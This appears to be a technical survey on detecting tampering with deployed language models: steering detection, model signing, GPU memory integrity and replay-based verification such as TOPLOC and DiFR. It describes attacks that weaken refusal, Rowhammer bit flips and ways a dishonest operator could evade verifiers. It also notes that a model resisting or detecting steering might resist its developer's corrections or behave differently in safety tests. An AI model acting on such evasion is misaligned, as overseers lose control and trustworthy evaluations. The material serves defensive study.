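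Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also converted the activations of intermediate layers into token scores. The signal was strong around layer 60 of 64, but the last few layers weakened it. Prompting does not reliably elicit the signal, however, because the same document reduced Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 75% to 38%.

The reports may be weak partly because developers train models to deny having thoughts. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) removed the refusal direction from Gemma 3 27B. Its detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and its false alarm rate rose from 0% to 7.3%. They traced detection to some features in later layers that promote the answer "no" by default, and a very large number of earlier features that respond to particular disturbances and together suppress that default. The experiment tested only whether the altered model detects other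 edits, not whether it detects that its refusals are missing.

### Training models to detect steering

In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven open-weight models to report injected vectors. The training used 500 concepts and two controls, random vectors of the same length and unedited activations. The correct answer for either control was that nothing had been injected. They then tested the models on 121 new concepts.

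| Model | Detected before training | Detected after training | Right concept named after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 71.2% |
| QwQ 32B | 5.8% | 94.8% | 70.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 90.8% | 78.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.7% | 86.9% | 68.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.6% | 85.5% | 71.4% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 38.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 29.1% |

None of the trained models gave a false alarm on the evaluation's 125 clean inputs, but this result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 2.4%. At that rate, a service with a million requests a day would have about 24,000 false alarms daily. In a separate test that varied the injection's position in the prompt, Gemma gave false alarms on 4–6% of clean inputs.

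Detection depended heavily on the vector's direction. Rivera and Africa computed vectors for the same concepts in several other ways, scaled them to equal length and tested Gemma on them. Gemma detected 64–96% of vectors from methods whose cosine similarity to the training vectors was about 0.7 or more, at most 9% from methods whose similarity was below 0.3, and no random vectors. So the model had learned to recognise a family of directions rather than tampering in general.

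The models fail on random vectors partly because they were trained to ignore them. This training is a problem because random vectors can weaken refusal, as Korznikov and colleagues found.

The training also damaged other abilities, most severely in Gemma and less so in the Qwen models. Gemma's score fell from 74% to 51% on MMLU and from 83% to 13% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Applying only half of the weight change brought the scores back to 71% and 78%, but detection fell to 43%.

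### Why equal-sized edits can differ in detectability

Rivera and Africa explain why detection is possible with a formula from statistics. Suppose an attacker adds αv to an activation, and that activations normally vary from prompt to prompt in a bell-shaped distribution. The best possible detector then depends on the signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = α√(vᵀΣ⁻¹v)

Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each entry of the activation normally varies and how the entries vary together. Its inverse, Σ⁻¹, gives little weight to directions in which activations normally vary a lot.

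Suppose activations have two entries that vary independently, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. Squaring these gives the variances, so Σ has 4 and 0.25 on its diagonal and Σ⁻¹ has 0.25 and 4. The table compares two edits of length 2. Its last column shows how many edits a detector would catch if its threshold allowed false alarms on 1% of clean activations.

| Edit αv | vᵀΣ⁻¹v | SNR | Edits detected |
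|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0.25 | 2 × √0.25 = 1 | 9% |
| (0, 2) | 4 | 2 × √4 = 4 | 95% |

The first edit shifts the activation by one standard deviation, which is easy to mistake for normal variation, while the second shifts it by four. The SNR also grows in proportion to α, which is consistent with the rise in Gemma's detection rate from 0% at α = 0.5 to 56% at 1 and 94% at 2.

The formula assumes the detector already has the direction v and the typical activation for the prompt. A detector tuned to the wrong direction can do much worse. For example, one that reads only the second entry would catch most edits like (0, 2), but an edit of (2, 0) would not change its reading. This is probably why the fine-tuned models missed vectors unlike those in their training. The formula also leaves out an edit's effect on the model's behaviour, so an edit that is hard to detect may be useless to an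 attacker.

### Detection without resistance

The models that learned to detect steering did not become better at resisting it. Rivera and Africa asked five of them 150 factual questions while steering each towards a particular wrong answer. Averaged over six steering strengths, all five gave that wrong answer more often after detection training than before. The increase ranged from 4 percentage points for Qwen 2.5 7B (24% to 29%) to 25 points for Gemma (14% to 40%).

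Part of the increase arose because the original models broke down under strong steering. At the highest strength, 55% of the original Qwen 2.5 32B's answers were incoherent, so they couldn't count as the chosen wrong answer. The trained models stayed fluent but were often wrong, which is arguably worse for an operator.

Detection training also weakened refusal. Without steering, Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 1% of harmful requests before the training and 23% after. With the strongest steering towards compliance, the figures were 19% and 55%. Rivera and Africa attribute much of this to fine-tuning itself, which can erode refusal even when the examples are harmless, as Guo and colleagues also found. Rivera and Africa compared the trained models only with the originals, so their results can't separate the effect of learning to detect steering from the effect of fine-tuning in general.

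Detecting an injection may fail to help a model resist it because detection happens on a separate path from the injection's effect on the answer. In Gemma, the layers after the injection gradually rotated the disturbance from each concept towards one shared direction, which led the model to report an injection. Adding the rotated disturbance directly at the last layer produced the same probability of a report as the full process. Nothing in this process subtracts the original vector, so it continues to influence the answer.

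Rivera and Africa suggest training models to answer correctly despite a disturbance, instead of just reporting it. A result from Mishra and colleagues suggests this is difficult. They tested a version of Llama 3 8B that had been given latent adversarial training, in which a model is trained to behave well while its activations are disturbed. Forcing the reply to begin with a compliant word made this version answer harmful requests 0% of the time, compared with 93% for the ordinary version. But steering still succeeded 91% of the time, compared with 99% for the ordinary version.

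### Recovery in the middle of an answer

Some models occasionally recover from steering without special training. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues call this endogenous steering resistance, where "endogenous" means arising from within, in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026). They put 38 "explain how" questions to five models of 2 to 70 billion parameters while adding a direction for an unrelated concept to the activations at every token. Another language model split each response into attempts wherever the steered model openly started again, and scored each attempt out of 100.

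Llama 3.3 70B started again in 7.4% of 4,877 responses, and in 3.8% its last attempt scored higher than its first. The other models recovered in less than 1%. There were no restarts in 7,892 responses without steering. In one case, Llama was explaining probability while the researchers steered it towards body positions. It wrote about standing and sitting, stopped to say it had made a mistake, then gave an explanation that scored 75, although it included a stray reference to a law of optics.

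Instructing the model to stop and get back on track if it noticed any drift raised the recovery rate to 14.8%. The method counts only explicit restarts, so it may miss less explicit recoveries.

A model may restart its answer because it notices its own off-topic text, even if it hasn't detected the edit to its activations. McKenzie and colleagues tested this by having the same model continue the openings of steered responses with steering turned off. It restarted in 7–13.5% of cases, compared with 2–3% in matched cases with steering. About 95% of the unsteered restarts improved the answer, compared with about half of the steered ones. The text alone can therefore trigger a restart, and steering makes a successful correction harder.

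A second control examined what happens after the restart. A model might stay on topic simply because its most recent text is on topic, without resisting the edit at all. The researchers took 447 recoveries and compared the scores of text written under steering in three conditions:

| Text written under steering | Average score |
|---|---|
| With no earlier text to build on | 8.7 |
| After an on-topic passage written without steering | 30.4 |
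| The model's own text after its restart | 54.5 |

On-topic context thus accounts for about half of the improvement. The rest could be resistance to the edit, or the wording of the correction may provide stronger context than an ordinary passage does. The comparison may also favour the model's own text, because the researchers selected cases in which the model had recovered.

Recovery depends partly on particular activations. Setting 26 sparse autoencoder features to zero reduced the recovery rate from 3.8% to 2.8%, while zeroing random features did not reduce it. An attacker with write access could in principle suppress such features too. Training is not an easy fix. When McKenzie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on examples of self-correction, it restarted more often, but the share of restarts that helped stayed the same.

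These experiments used errors that are obvious in the text, such as an answer about probability that begins with body positions. A recommendation of Mercedes in answer to a question about cars would not be obviously off topic. McKenzie and colleagues did not test steering towards harmful content, so their recovery rates are weak evidence about attacks on refusal.

### States that no prompt can produce

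Mishra and colleagues' theorem that steering almost surely produces activations no prompt could produce seems to offer a perfect test for tampering.

The proof treats the distance between a steered activation for one prompt and the ordinary activation for another as a function of the model's weights. This function is analytic, meaning that it equals a power series near every point. An analytic function that isn't zero everywhere can be zero only on a set with no volume, as a sine curve is zero only at separate points. Mishra and colleagues show that the distance is above zero for at least one choice of weights, so weights that start out random and then go through ordinary training have probability zero of producing an exact match.

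They also tried to recover prompts from activations in three models of about a billion parameters or fewer. Their search worked on ordinary activations, but on steered activations it found no match at the first token. The closest ordinary activations still usually belonged to the original prompt. No prompt could produce the steered state, but it resembled the state that the original prompt would normally have produced.

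This limits how much the theorem helps with detection. In the two-entry example, the edit (2, 0) would almost surely produce an activation that no prompt can reach, yet it is only one standard deviation from normal. Checking for an exact match would require recomputing the activation from the prompt with clean weights, and a tampered model has no clean copy of itself. An operator could recompute it from outside, but would have to allow for small rounding differences in normal operation. The proof doesn't cover quantisation, which stores numbers at low precision, though a test on one 4-bit model gave similar results.

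Mishra and colleagues also found that similar behaviour can come from different internal states. Prompts containing 32 or 64 examples of harmful answers overcame refusal in a small Llama model, but moved its activations further from those produced by steering. A detector tuned to either steering or prompt attacks might therefore miss the other.

### Hostile and corrective edits

A model that could resist an attacker's edits might also resist its developer's. McKenzie and colleagues point out that a model cannot distinguish harmful steering from steering meant to make it safer or more honest. The brand-promoting plugin and a genuine plugin for strengthening refusal both add vectors to the residual stream, so a model that resisted every unusual addition would resist both.

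Detection alone could also be a problem for developers. Researchers sometimes steer a model during safety tests so that it behaves as though it were in normal use. Rivera and Africa warn that a model able to detect the steering could behave differently, which would make the results misleading.

Developers could instead try to build their controls into the model from the start. *Steerable by Design* (2026) describes a model that learns to respond to steering during pretraining. An attacker who could subtract a concept's direction from the residual stream weakened this control about as much as they weakened steering added after training. Activations don't show whether a developer or an intruder added a vector, so the operator has to use safeguards outside the model to control who can edit the activations.

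## What can an operator check, and how fast can it recover?

An honest operator who can't rely on the model to report tampering can compare the system with a trusted reference. This integrity check detects changes only in the parts it covers. An unchanged weight file doesn't show that the activations are untouched, because they also depend on the computation graph, the add-ons, the serving program and whatever is in the GPU's memory at the time.

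### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length called a hash, which is 256 bits long for the widely used SHA-256. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing even one bit of the file gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same SHA-256 hash as a given file. An operator can therefore check whether a 140-gigabyte file has changed by hashing it and comparing the 64-character result with the hash of the original.

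Simple checksums work well against random faults, but an attacker can choose changes that leave the checksum the same. Suppose the checksum is the sum of three weights, 3, 5 and 8. A fault that turns the 3 into a 4 changes the sum from 16 to 17, but an attacker who also turns the 5 into a 4 brings it back to 16. The operator needs a cryptographic hash to detect deliberate changes.

The operator also needs a trustworthy copy of the original hash, since someone who can replace a file on a website can often replace the hash published beside it. Publishers solve this by using a private key to compute a digital signature from the hash. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't produce a new one. Sigstore, a common signing system, can also record signatures in a public log and supply certificates that tie a key to an identity. *Sentry* (2025) applies this arrangement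 to models and datasets.

A valid signature shows who signed a file and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't show that the file is safe, because a malicious supplier can sign a harmful steering vector too.

### Who signs models, and who checks?

The main standard for signing models is OpenSSF Model Signing, from the Open Source Security Foundation. Its software reached version 1.0 in April 2025 and supports models of any format and size (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*). NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF also reports a prototype that automatically signs models when their authors upload them to Kaggle, Google's model hub.

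Signature checking has lagged behind signing. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) reports that operators still have to set up signature checks by hand for models their servers download. The paper proposes a built-in check for KServe, a widely used serving platform, and KServe's developers were still reviewing the proposal.

Speed is probably not the main obstacle to checking a model by hashing it. Kliukovkin found that hashing a model while it downloads adds less than 0.1% to the delivery time, though a separate pass after the download adds up to 53%. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025), however, argues that ordinary processors are too slow to hash the largest models at every stage of their use, since these can exceed a terabyte, and proposes hashing them on GPUs.

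According to *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026), signatures also often cover only some files, such as the weights, and leave out configuration files and the templates that arrange a user's message into a prompt. The paper's attack works through these unsigned files. It fails if the publisher signs the whole release and the operator verifies all of it when running the model, but the paper reports that this is rare on open model hubs.

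### Signed weights and unsigned copies

Many people run a quantised (lower-precision) copy of a model, usually made by a third party, instead of the weights the developer signed. The third party can sign its copy, but that signature doesn't show that the copy was honestly converted from the original weights. To check that, someone has to repeat the conversion and compare hashes.

*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined whether outsiders could do this for 198 of the most downloaded repositories in GGUF, a common format for quantised models. None recorded enough information, partly because the format has no field for details such as the compiler and its rounding settings.

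The researchers then tried to reproduce files from four of the repositories. Using only the published information, they could not reproduce any file in the most common type of quantisation. After they supplied two missing details, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly on one kind of processor and five of eight on another. They also found a compiler setting that produced identical files on all the platforms they tested and worsened perplexity by only 0.06%. The problem therefore seems fixable if publishers record a little more information.

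Accepting a near match would be risky. Liu and Tsai estimate that changes to about 0.2% of the weights could pass for ordinary rounding differences, and their statistical test missed a targeted edit. Even an exact match doesn't prove the model is safe, because somebody could have designed the original weights to misbehave only after quantisation, and a conversion without tampering would then reproduce the bad model.

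### Which check covers which part?

| Where the tampering is | A check that can detect it | A check that misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Weight file | Hash compared with the publisher's signed hash | Error-correcting memory, which preserves whatever the server loads |
| Quantised copy | Repeating the conversion and comparing hashes | Signature on the original weights |
| Computation graph | Hash of the whole deployment file | Hash of the weights alone |
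| Add-on altered after publication | Hash compared with the supplier's signed hash | Hash of the model |
| Add-on that was malicious from the start | Test of its effects, such as its overlap with the refusal direction | The supplier's signature |
| Serving code, templates and settings | Signature on the whole release | Signature on the weights alone |
| Weights in GPU memory | Error-correcting memory, or a test such as LM-Fix | Hash of the file on disk |
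| Cached block | Checksum computed when the server stores the block | LM-Fix, whose test text doesn't use that block |
| Activations during a request | Running the request again on a clean system | Any check of the weights |

Schulz and colleagues recommend that operators check for altered graphs by comparing every newly deployed graph with a stored baseline. They also propose a public registry of hashes for trusted graphs, which would help operators who have no baseline.

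Most of these checks also leave a gap between when a model is checked and when it is used. In Kliukovkin's design, the server verifies a model once, at startup. A malicious program that shares the model's storage could alter the files afterwards. The check doesn't run again if only the serving program restarts, so a restart may load files changed since the check.

### Error-correcting memory

Once the weights are in GPU memory, the first protection is error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits that let the hardware detect and correct bit flips. A simple version stores every bit four times, so 0 becomes 0000 and 1 becomes 1111. If one bit of 0000 flips, the result is 0001, which is closer to 0000 than to 1111, so the memory restores it. Two flips give 0011, which is equally far from both, so the memory can only report an error. Three flips give 0111, which the memory wrongly changes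 to 1111.

NVIDIA's workstation GPUs have the same strengths and limits but use far fewer extra bits. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) infer that one extra byte protects every 16 bytes of data. This protection takes up 6.25% of memory and can slow programs by up to 10%, which may be why some cloud providers leave it off. The researchers rented three of their four GPU models from a provider that didn't let them turn it on.

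GPUThor strengthens the Rowhammer attack from the same group's earlier GPUHammer study, and assumes the attacker can run ordinary programs on the GPU. On an A6000 with error correction on, the attack caused 94 errors that the hardware detected but couldn't correct, and one that the hardware silently "corrected" to a wrong value. Each detected, uncorrectable error stops every program on the GPU until somebody resets the GPU. The attack caused about one of these an hour, so if each repair took 0.3 hours, the machine would be unavailable about 23% of the time.

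For an operator worried about wrong answers, 94 crashes for every silent error is a fairly good result, since crashes are hard to miss. But the researchers also took control of the host computer despite the error correction, in a test where no other customer shared the GPU. An attacker with that control has the powers of an intruder on the server and doesn't need to flip bits in the model.

NVIDIA responded on August 21, 2026, according to The Next Web's article *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*. OSG (2026), a consortium that pools computers for research, relayed the advice to its members. NVIDIA recommends combining error correction with an IOMMU, hardware that restricts which parts of the computer's main memory the GPU can reach. It also advises operators to watch for memory errors and unexpected resets, and to review who shares their GPUs. The researchers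 go further and advise against sharing a GPU between customers who don't trust each other. AMD's December 2025 bulletin on GPUHammer points to error correction as protection for AMD cards, but it predates GPUThor.

A sudden rise in corrected errors can reveal an attack, but Lin and colleagues found that the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors. Choosing a different GPU may help more. The attack flipped no bits on several other models, including the A10, L4, L40 and A30, although a stronger version might flip some.

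### Testing the weights in memory

An operator can also test the loaded weights by running the model on a fixed text. *LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) records an undamaged model's last-layer outputs for this text. The server later runs the text again and compares the outputs. Because later layers build on earlier ones, a changed weight almost anywhere in the model tends to alter the outputs.

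Longer texts exercise more of the weights but take more time. The researchers flipped single random bits 500,000 times in each of ten models. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, with a test after every answer:

| Length of test text | Flips detected | Added running time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 18.9% | 0.5% |
| 10 tokens | 69.1% | 0.6% |
| 100 tokens | 89.6% | 2.2% |
| 200 tokens | 93.6% | 4.0% |
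| 1,000 tokens | 98.1% | 17.0% |

At 200 tokens, LM-Fix's detection rate ranged from 91.1% to 99.8% across the ten models, and the added time ranged from 1.0% to 7.7%. Five of the ten models fell short of the rate of over 94% given in the paper's abstract. LM-Fix also detected every instance of two published attacks that remove refusal by flipping 5 to 25 chosen bits, but only one model was tested.

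Repeating the test doesn't find the flips it missed, since the same text and weights give the same numbers. The missed flips were mostly in the lowest bits and had no meaningful effect on perplexity, so most of them are probably harmless. The test is much weaker against a backdoor triggered by a secret phrase, because the fixed text doesn't contain the phrase.

LM-Fix can also restore damaged weights without reloading the model. Before deployment, it multiplies the weights by known numbers and stores the results. Suppose two weights are 3 and 5 and the known numbers are 1 and 2, so the stored result is 3 × 1 + 5 × 2 = 13. If a flip turns the 3 into a 7, the result becomes 17. Once the server finds which weight changed, it subtracts the difference of 4 from 7 to recover the original 3. LM-Fix can recover up to 50 weights per layer, and the stored results take up 1.9–5% as much memory as the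 model.

Tahmasivand and colleagues report that this recovery method is over 100 times faster than reloading the whole model. They don't give the time in seconds, but if a reload took a minute, recovery would take less than 0.6 seconds. The method in effect rolls back a few weights to their exact original values.

### Checking cached blocks

Yamamoto and Matsuura propose a checksum for the shared blocks of the KV cache. The server computes it when it stores a block and verifies it before each use. In their test, the checksum detected all 120 injected bit flips, with no false alarms and a negligible loss of speed. With this check, a damaged block could affect at most one batch (the group of requests that the server processes together), unless the flip happened just after the check.

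The checksum confirms only that a block hasn't changed since the server stored it. If a malicious plugin altered the activations while the model was processing the opening text, the server would compute the checksum from the altered block, and every later check would pass. An intruder who can write to both the block and its checksum could also evade the check by changing both.

Yamamoto and Matsuura sent the vLLM developers a patch in April 2026, but the developers declined it because they considered the threat implausible in current deployments. Their judgement about the likelihood of an attack was reasonable, since nobody had shown that an attacker could flip a bit in a long-lived shared block. But the check adds so little overhead that it may be worth having for accidental faults alone.

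### Why not just watch the answers?

Operators already monitor their models' answers, but a few more ordinary mistakes are hard to notice. In the KV-cache experiments, one flip spoiled 0.31% of the answers that would otherwise have been right. If a model normally got 80% of trivia questions right, that would raise its error rate from 20% to about 20.25%. With n graded answers, chance alone typically moves the measured error rate by about √(0.2 × 0.8 / n). The operator would need about 104,000 graded answers before the rise was twice as large as this chance variation. By then the flip would have spoiled about 260 answers.

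Multiple-choice questions are easier to monitor because a flip makes 3.8% of the right answers wrong. By the same calculation, if a model normally gets 60% right, the operator needs about 1,850 graded answers to detect the drop. But customers' questions don't come with an answer key, so the operator would have to keep sending test questions through the same cached block.

### How the interval between checks sets the damage

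A flip spoils h × N answers on average, where h is the share of right answers that a flip makes wrong and N is the number of requests that read the damaged block and that the model would otherwise have answered correctly. Over 100,000 such requests, one flip would spoil about 310 trivia answers or 3,800 multiple-choice answers.

Regrouping the requests without a flip would spoil about 1,500 of the multiple-choice answers. The totals for a flip don't subtract any wrong answers that it happens to correct, so they overstate the net loss of accuracy, although customers would still receive the spoiled answers.

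The operator can do little about h but can reduce N by checking more often. The table assumes 10,000 such requests an hour and the worst case for timing, a flip immediately after a check. The first row uses 20 hours because Yamamoto and Matsuura cite records from a large provider in which some system-prompt blocks stayed in use that long.

| Checks | Requests affected | Trivia answers spoiled | Multiple-choice answers spoiled |
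|---|---|---|---|
| None, block in use for 20 hours | 200,000 | 620 | 7,600 |
| Every hour | 10,000 | 31 | 380 |
| Every minute | 167 | 0.5 | 6 |
| Before every batch of 32 | 32 | 0.1 | 1 |

A flip at a random moment between two checks would do half as much damage on average. The harm rates come from one model with one system prompt. Totals for another service could differ a lot, but they would still grow in proportion to the interval between checks. The same reasoning applies to damaged weights, but they affect every request, and nobody has measured h for them in this way.

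### When rollback is fast

A damaged cache block is the easiest thing to replace because the opening text that the server must reprocess is short. In Yamamoto and Matsuura's experiments, it was only 96 tokens.

Reloading weights takes longer, and the time depends mostly on where the trusted copy is. Kliukovkin measured how long a new server took to give its first prediction, using 140 GB of files, the size of a model with 70 billion parameters. It took 11.7 seconds when the machine already had a local copy and 40.7 minutes when it had to download the files again.

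The 11.7 seconds hardly depended on the size of the files, so it probably doesn't include reading all 140 GB into GPU memory. Reading them at 5 GB per second would add 28 seconds. The operator should also hash the local copy before trusting it, which would add another 70 seconds at 2 GB per second. The whole rollback would still take less than two minutes.

If the fault has crashed the GPU, the reset may take longer than the reload. Lin and colleagues use 0.3 hours (18 minutes) for a cloud machine. In the meantime, operators can send requests to another machine, provided the attacker hasn't reached that one too.

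### When rollback fails

Rollback can't help an operator whose only copy of the model was bad when it arrived. An operator who hashes a downloaded model on arrival can later check whether it has changed since then, but this won't reveal a backdoor that was there from the start. For most popular quantised models, the operator can't yet check for one by repeating the conversion from published records.

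The hash check can also fail because an intruder with full control of a server can change the program that computes the hashes, the stored references or the result that the operator sees. Keeping the references on another machine helps, but the intruder could still present clean files for inspection while running different ones. After such a break-in, wiping the server and rebuilding it from copies kept elsewhere is safer than trusting its report that the weights match. The operator also has to remove the cause, since a neighbour who can still flip bits in the GPU's memory can damage the fresh copy too.

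Rollback does not correct answers that customers have already received. An operator that kept logs can rerun the requests made since the last successful check on the clean model and compare the answers. How much this helps depends on the task. Of 100,000 trivia answers that should have been right, about 530 would differ, and about 310 of those would be wrong, so a few people could review them all. Of 100,000 such answers to multiple-choice reasoning questions, where the full text varies much more, about 64,000 would differ and only 3,800 of those would be wrong. Comparing only the final letters would narrow these down, but the operator would still have to work out which of the two letters was right.

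## Can a customer verify a model that someone else runs?

A customer sees only the text a service returns. The operator can report that its hashes match, but it may be lying, perhaps to hide that it serves a cheaper model, or an intruder may control the server that produces the report. The customer needs evidence that doesn't depend on the operator's report.

### Running the model again

A verifier (the customer, or an auditor the customer trusts) can feed the prompt and the returned answer into a clean copy of the model and compare the results with the operator's. This is called replay. It is faster than generating the answer, which a model does one token at a time, because the verifier already has the whole text and can process all its tokens together. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports a speedup of three to five times.

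Verification is difficult because two honest runs seldom match exactly. Rounding varies with the order of additions, which depends on the type of GPU, the software and, as in the cache experiments, how the server groups its requests. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each step rounds back down, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which one prompt, run 1,000 times on Qwen3-235B, produced 80 different answers, although the program always picked the most probable token.

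Honest runs of the same model can produce slightly different activations, so comparing hashes of the activations would reject honest operators. Special software can make runs identical when both sides use the same program on the same type of GPU, but operators use many different programs and GPUs. In practice, a replay check has to tolerate small differences.

### TOPLOC

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compares activations from the model's last layer. The operator records the 128 largest values once for the prompt and once for every 32 tokens of the answer. Rounding affects large values less. At the 2,048th token written by Llama 3.1 8B, the exponents in two honest runs matched for 99.5% of the 128 largest values but only 91.5% of all 4,096 values.

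The operator then packs the positions and values into a polynomial with 128 coefficients, which returns each recorded value when the verifier enters that value's position. This takes 258 bytes per 32 tokens, compared with about 262,000 for the full activations. The verifier replays the text, finds its own 128 largest values and looks up the operator's values at those positions. It rejects the answer if more than 38 exponents differ, or if the remaining digits differ too much on average.

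| What differed between the two runs | Exponents that differed, out of 128 |
|---|---|
| Type or number of GPUs | At most 20 |
| Software for the attention layers | At most 28 |
| Hidden instruction to praise tacos | At least 67 |
| Hidden instruction to avoid talking about poverty | At least 74 |
| Hidden instruction to advertise a vitamin mix | At least 95 |
| The model itself | At least 125 |

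Ong and colleagues report no false positives or false negatives. They set the limit of 38 after analysing these same kinds of runs, so the perfect score slightly overstates the test's accuracy, but the gap between 28 and 67 is wide. They found a much smaller gap between a model running at 8 bits and one running at 16, and they expect slight prompt edits and light fine-tuning to be much harder to detect.

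TOPLOC takes little time to run. For Llama 2 13B, the operator spent 0.26 milliseconds per token and the verifier 81 milliseconds per check, on a GPU that could hold the model. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a project that used TOPLOC while training a model partly on strangers' computers. Verifiers could check batches up to 100 times faster than the contributors generated them, and could check a random sample instead of every batch. Contributors who failed a check lost their reward and paid a penalty, and nobody knew in advance which batches would be checked.

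Random checks work well against widespread tampering. If a verifier checks 1% of answers, the chance that n altered answers all go unchecked is 0.99ⁿ, which drops below 5% at about 300 answers. But if an operator alters only one answer, there is a 99% chance that it goes unchecked.

### Why matching activations don't prove how the text was written

An operator could add a sentence recommending Mercedes to a finished answer, run the correct model over the edited text, and record the activations. A verifier who runs the same model over the same text would get a match. Karvonen and colleagues point out that such a match shows only that the model can process the text in this way, not that it generated the text. Ong and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, in which a cheap model generates the answer and the advertised model only processes it.

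A dishonest operator can hide a steering vector the same way, by steering the model while it writes, then removing the vector and recording clean activations for the resulting text. An honest operator who has unknowingly installed a malicious plugin would record the steered activations, so the check could detect the plugin. Activation checks therefore protect customers better when the operator is a victim than when it is the attacker.

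### DiFR

Karvonen and colleagues address this gap with Token-DiFR, which checks the choice of each token. Many serving programs choose a token by adding random noise to every token's score and taking the highest total. The noise comes from a seed, a starting number that fixes all the later "random" numbers. If the customer sets the seed, the verifier can reproduce the noise and work out which token should have won. In this invented example, the next word is a car brand:

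| Token | Model's score | Noise from the seed | Total | Margin if the operator returned it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo | 5.00 | 0.30 | 5.30 | 0 |
| Toyota | 4.20 | 1.05 | 5.25 | 0.05 |
| Mercedes | 1.50 | −0.20 | 1.30 | 4.00 |

The margin is the highest token total minus the returned token's total. Rounding could explain a margin of 0.05, but hardly one of 4. Over 98% of tokens matched exactly in honest runs, so the operator has little freedom in choosing tokens. The verifier caps very large margins, averages all the margins over many tokens, and compares the result with averages from honest runs on several kinds of GPU.

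A companion method, Activation-DiFR, compresses the activation a into a few numbers, f = Pa, where P is a random matrix that both sides generate from a shared seed. The verifier does the same with its own activation and measures the distance between the two results. This random compression roughly preserves distances between activations. Activation-DiFR needed 25–75% less data than TOPLOC to achieve the same detection performance.

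The results below are for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models tested. The score covers only thresholds that flag at most 1% of honest batches. A score of 1 means the test perfectly separates honest batches from altered ones, and 0.5 means it does no better than guessing.

| What the operator changed | Token-DiFR, 300 tokens | Token-DiFR, 10,000 tokens | Activation-DiFR, 16 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
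| Weights stored at 4 bits | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| KV cache stored at 8 bits | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Different seed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| Slightly more random sampling | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

Activation-DiFR detected changes to the computation within a few tokens. It did not detect a wrong seed, as expected, since it doesn't check how the operator chose the tokens. Neither method detected the small increase in randomness in this test, though Token-DiFR did when the operator and verifier used the same setup.

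Averages can also hide rare deviations. In another test, 1% of tokens were picked at random from the model's two most likely tokens. The average margin did not detect this on Qwen3-30B-A3B, but a score that counted only the most extreme margins separated the batches perfectly at 10,000 tokens.

What counts as harmless is partly a choice. On this model, a second widely used serving program produced margins about as large as those from the 8-bit cache, and Karvonen and colleagues left it out of their main set of honest runs. If they had included it, the check would have let more tampering pass.

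None of these tests used a steering vector or a bit flip. A plugin that inserts a brand should produce large margins wherever the clean model would have named a different one. A flipped bit in a shared cache block would probably be harder to detect, because most of the answers that such flips changed contained a near-tie between two tokens, which gives a small margin.

### Checking real services

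When a program always picks the most probable token, it uses no random noise, so the verifier needs no seed. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues used this setting to audit five public services offering Llama 3.1 8B, with 2,000 prompts and about 500,000 tokens per service. Groq's answers were close to the 16-bit reference's, and SiliconFlow's were consistent with the 8-bit version it advertised. Answers from Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more.

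Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older template with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of the difference, so the difference isn't evidence of tampering. A replay can show that a service departs from the reference, but not why. A dishonest operator could also behave well only on requests with this setting, so checking ordinary traffic requires control of the seed.

Replay needs the weights, so the company that owns a closed model can use it but customers can't. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) propose replaying the main server's traffic on a separate, isolated server to detect an intruder smuggling the weights out inside ordinary answers. For a one-terabyte model, they estimate that the check would lengthen the theft from about a day to more than 200 days. It would also flag other altered answers,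 but customers would have to trust the company to report the result truthfully.

### Committing to a computation

An operator can also commit to its activations when it answers, and reveal some of them later on request. A hash tree makes this possible with very little data. Suppose there are four values, x₁ to x₄, and H is a hash function:

h₁ = H(x₁), h₂ = H(x₂), h₃ = H(x₃), h₄ = H(x₄)

h₁₂ = H(h₁, h₂), h₃₄ = H(h₃, h₄)

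root = H(h₁₂, h₃₄)

The operator sends only the root with its answer. If the verifier later asks for x₃, the operator sends x₃, h₄ and h₁₂. The verifier computes h₃, then h₃₄, then the root, and compares it with the one it already has. A different x₃ would give a different root, so the operator can't change x₃ after sending the root. For a million values, the verifier needs only about 20 hashes for each value it checks.

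The tree fixes the values but doesn't show that they are correct. To check this, the verifier asks for an activation and the numbers used to compute it, then repeats that small calculation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) takes this approach. Committing to a whole run took 5.8 milliseconds, checking a sampled path took about 12 milliseconds, and the proof was 3.4 megabytes.

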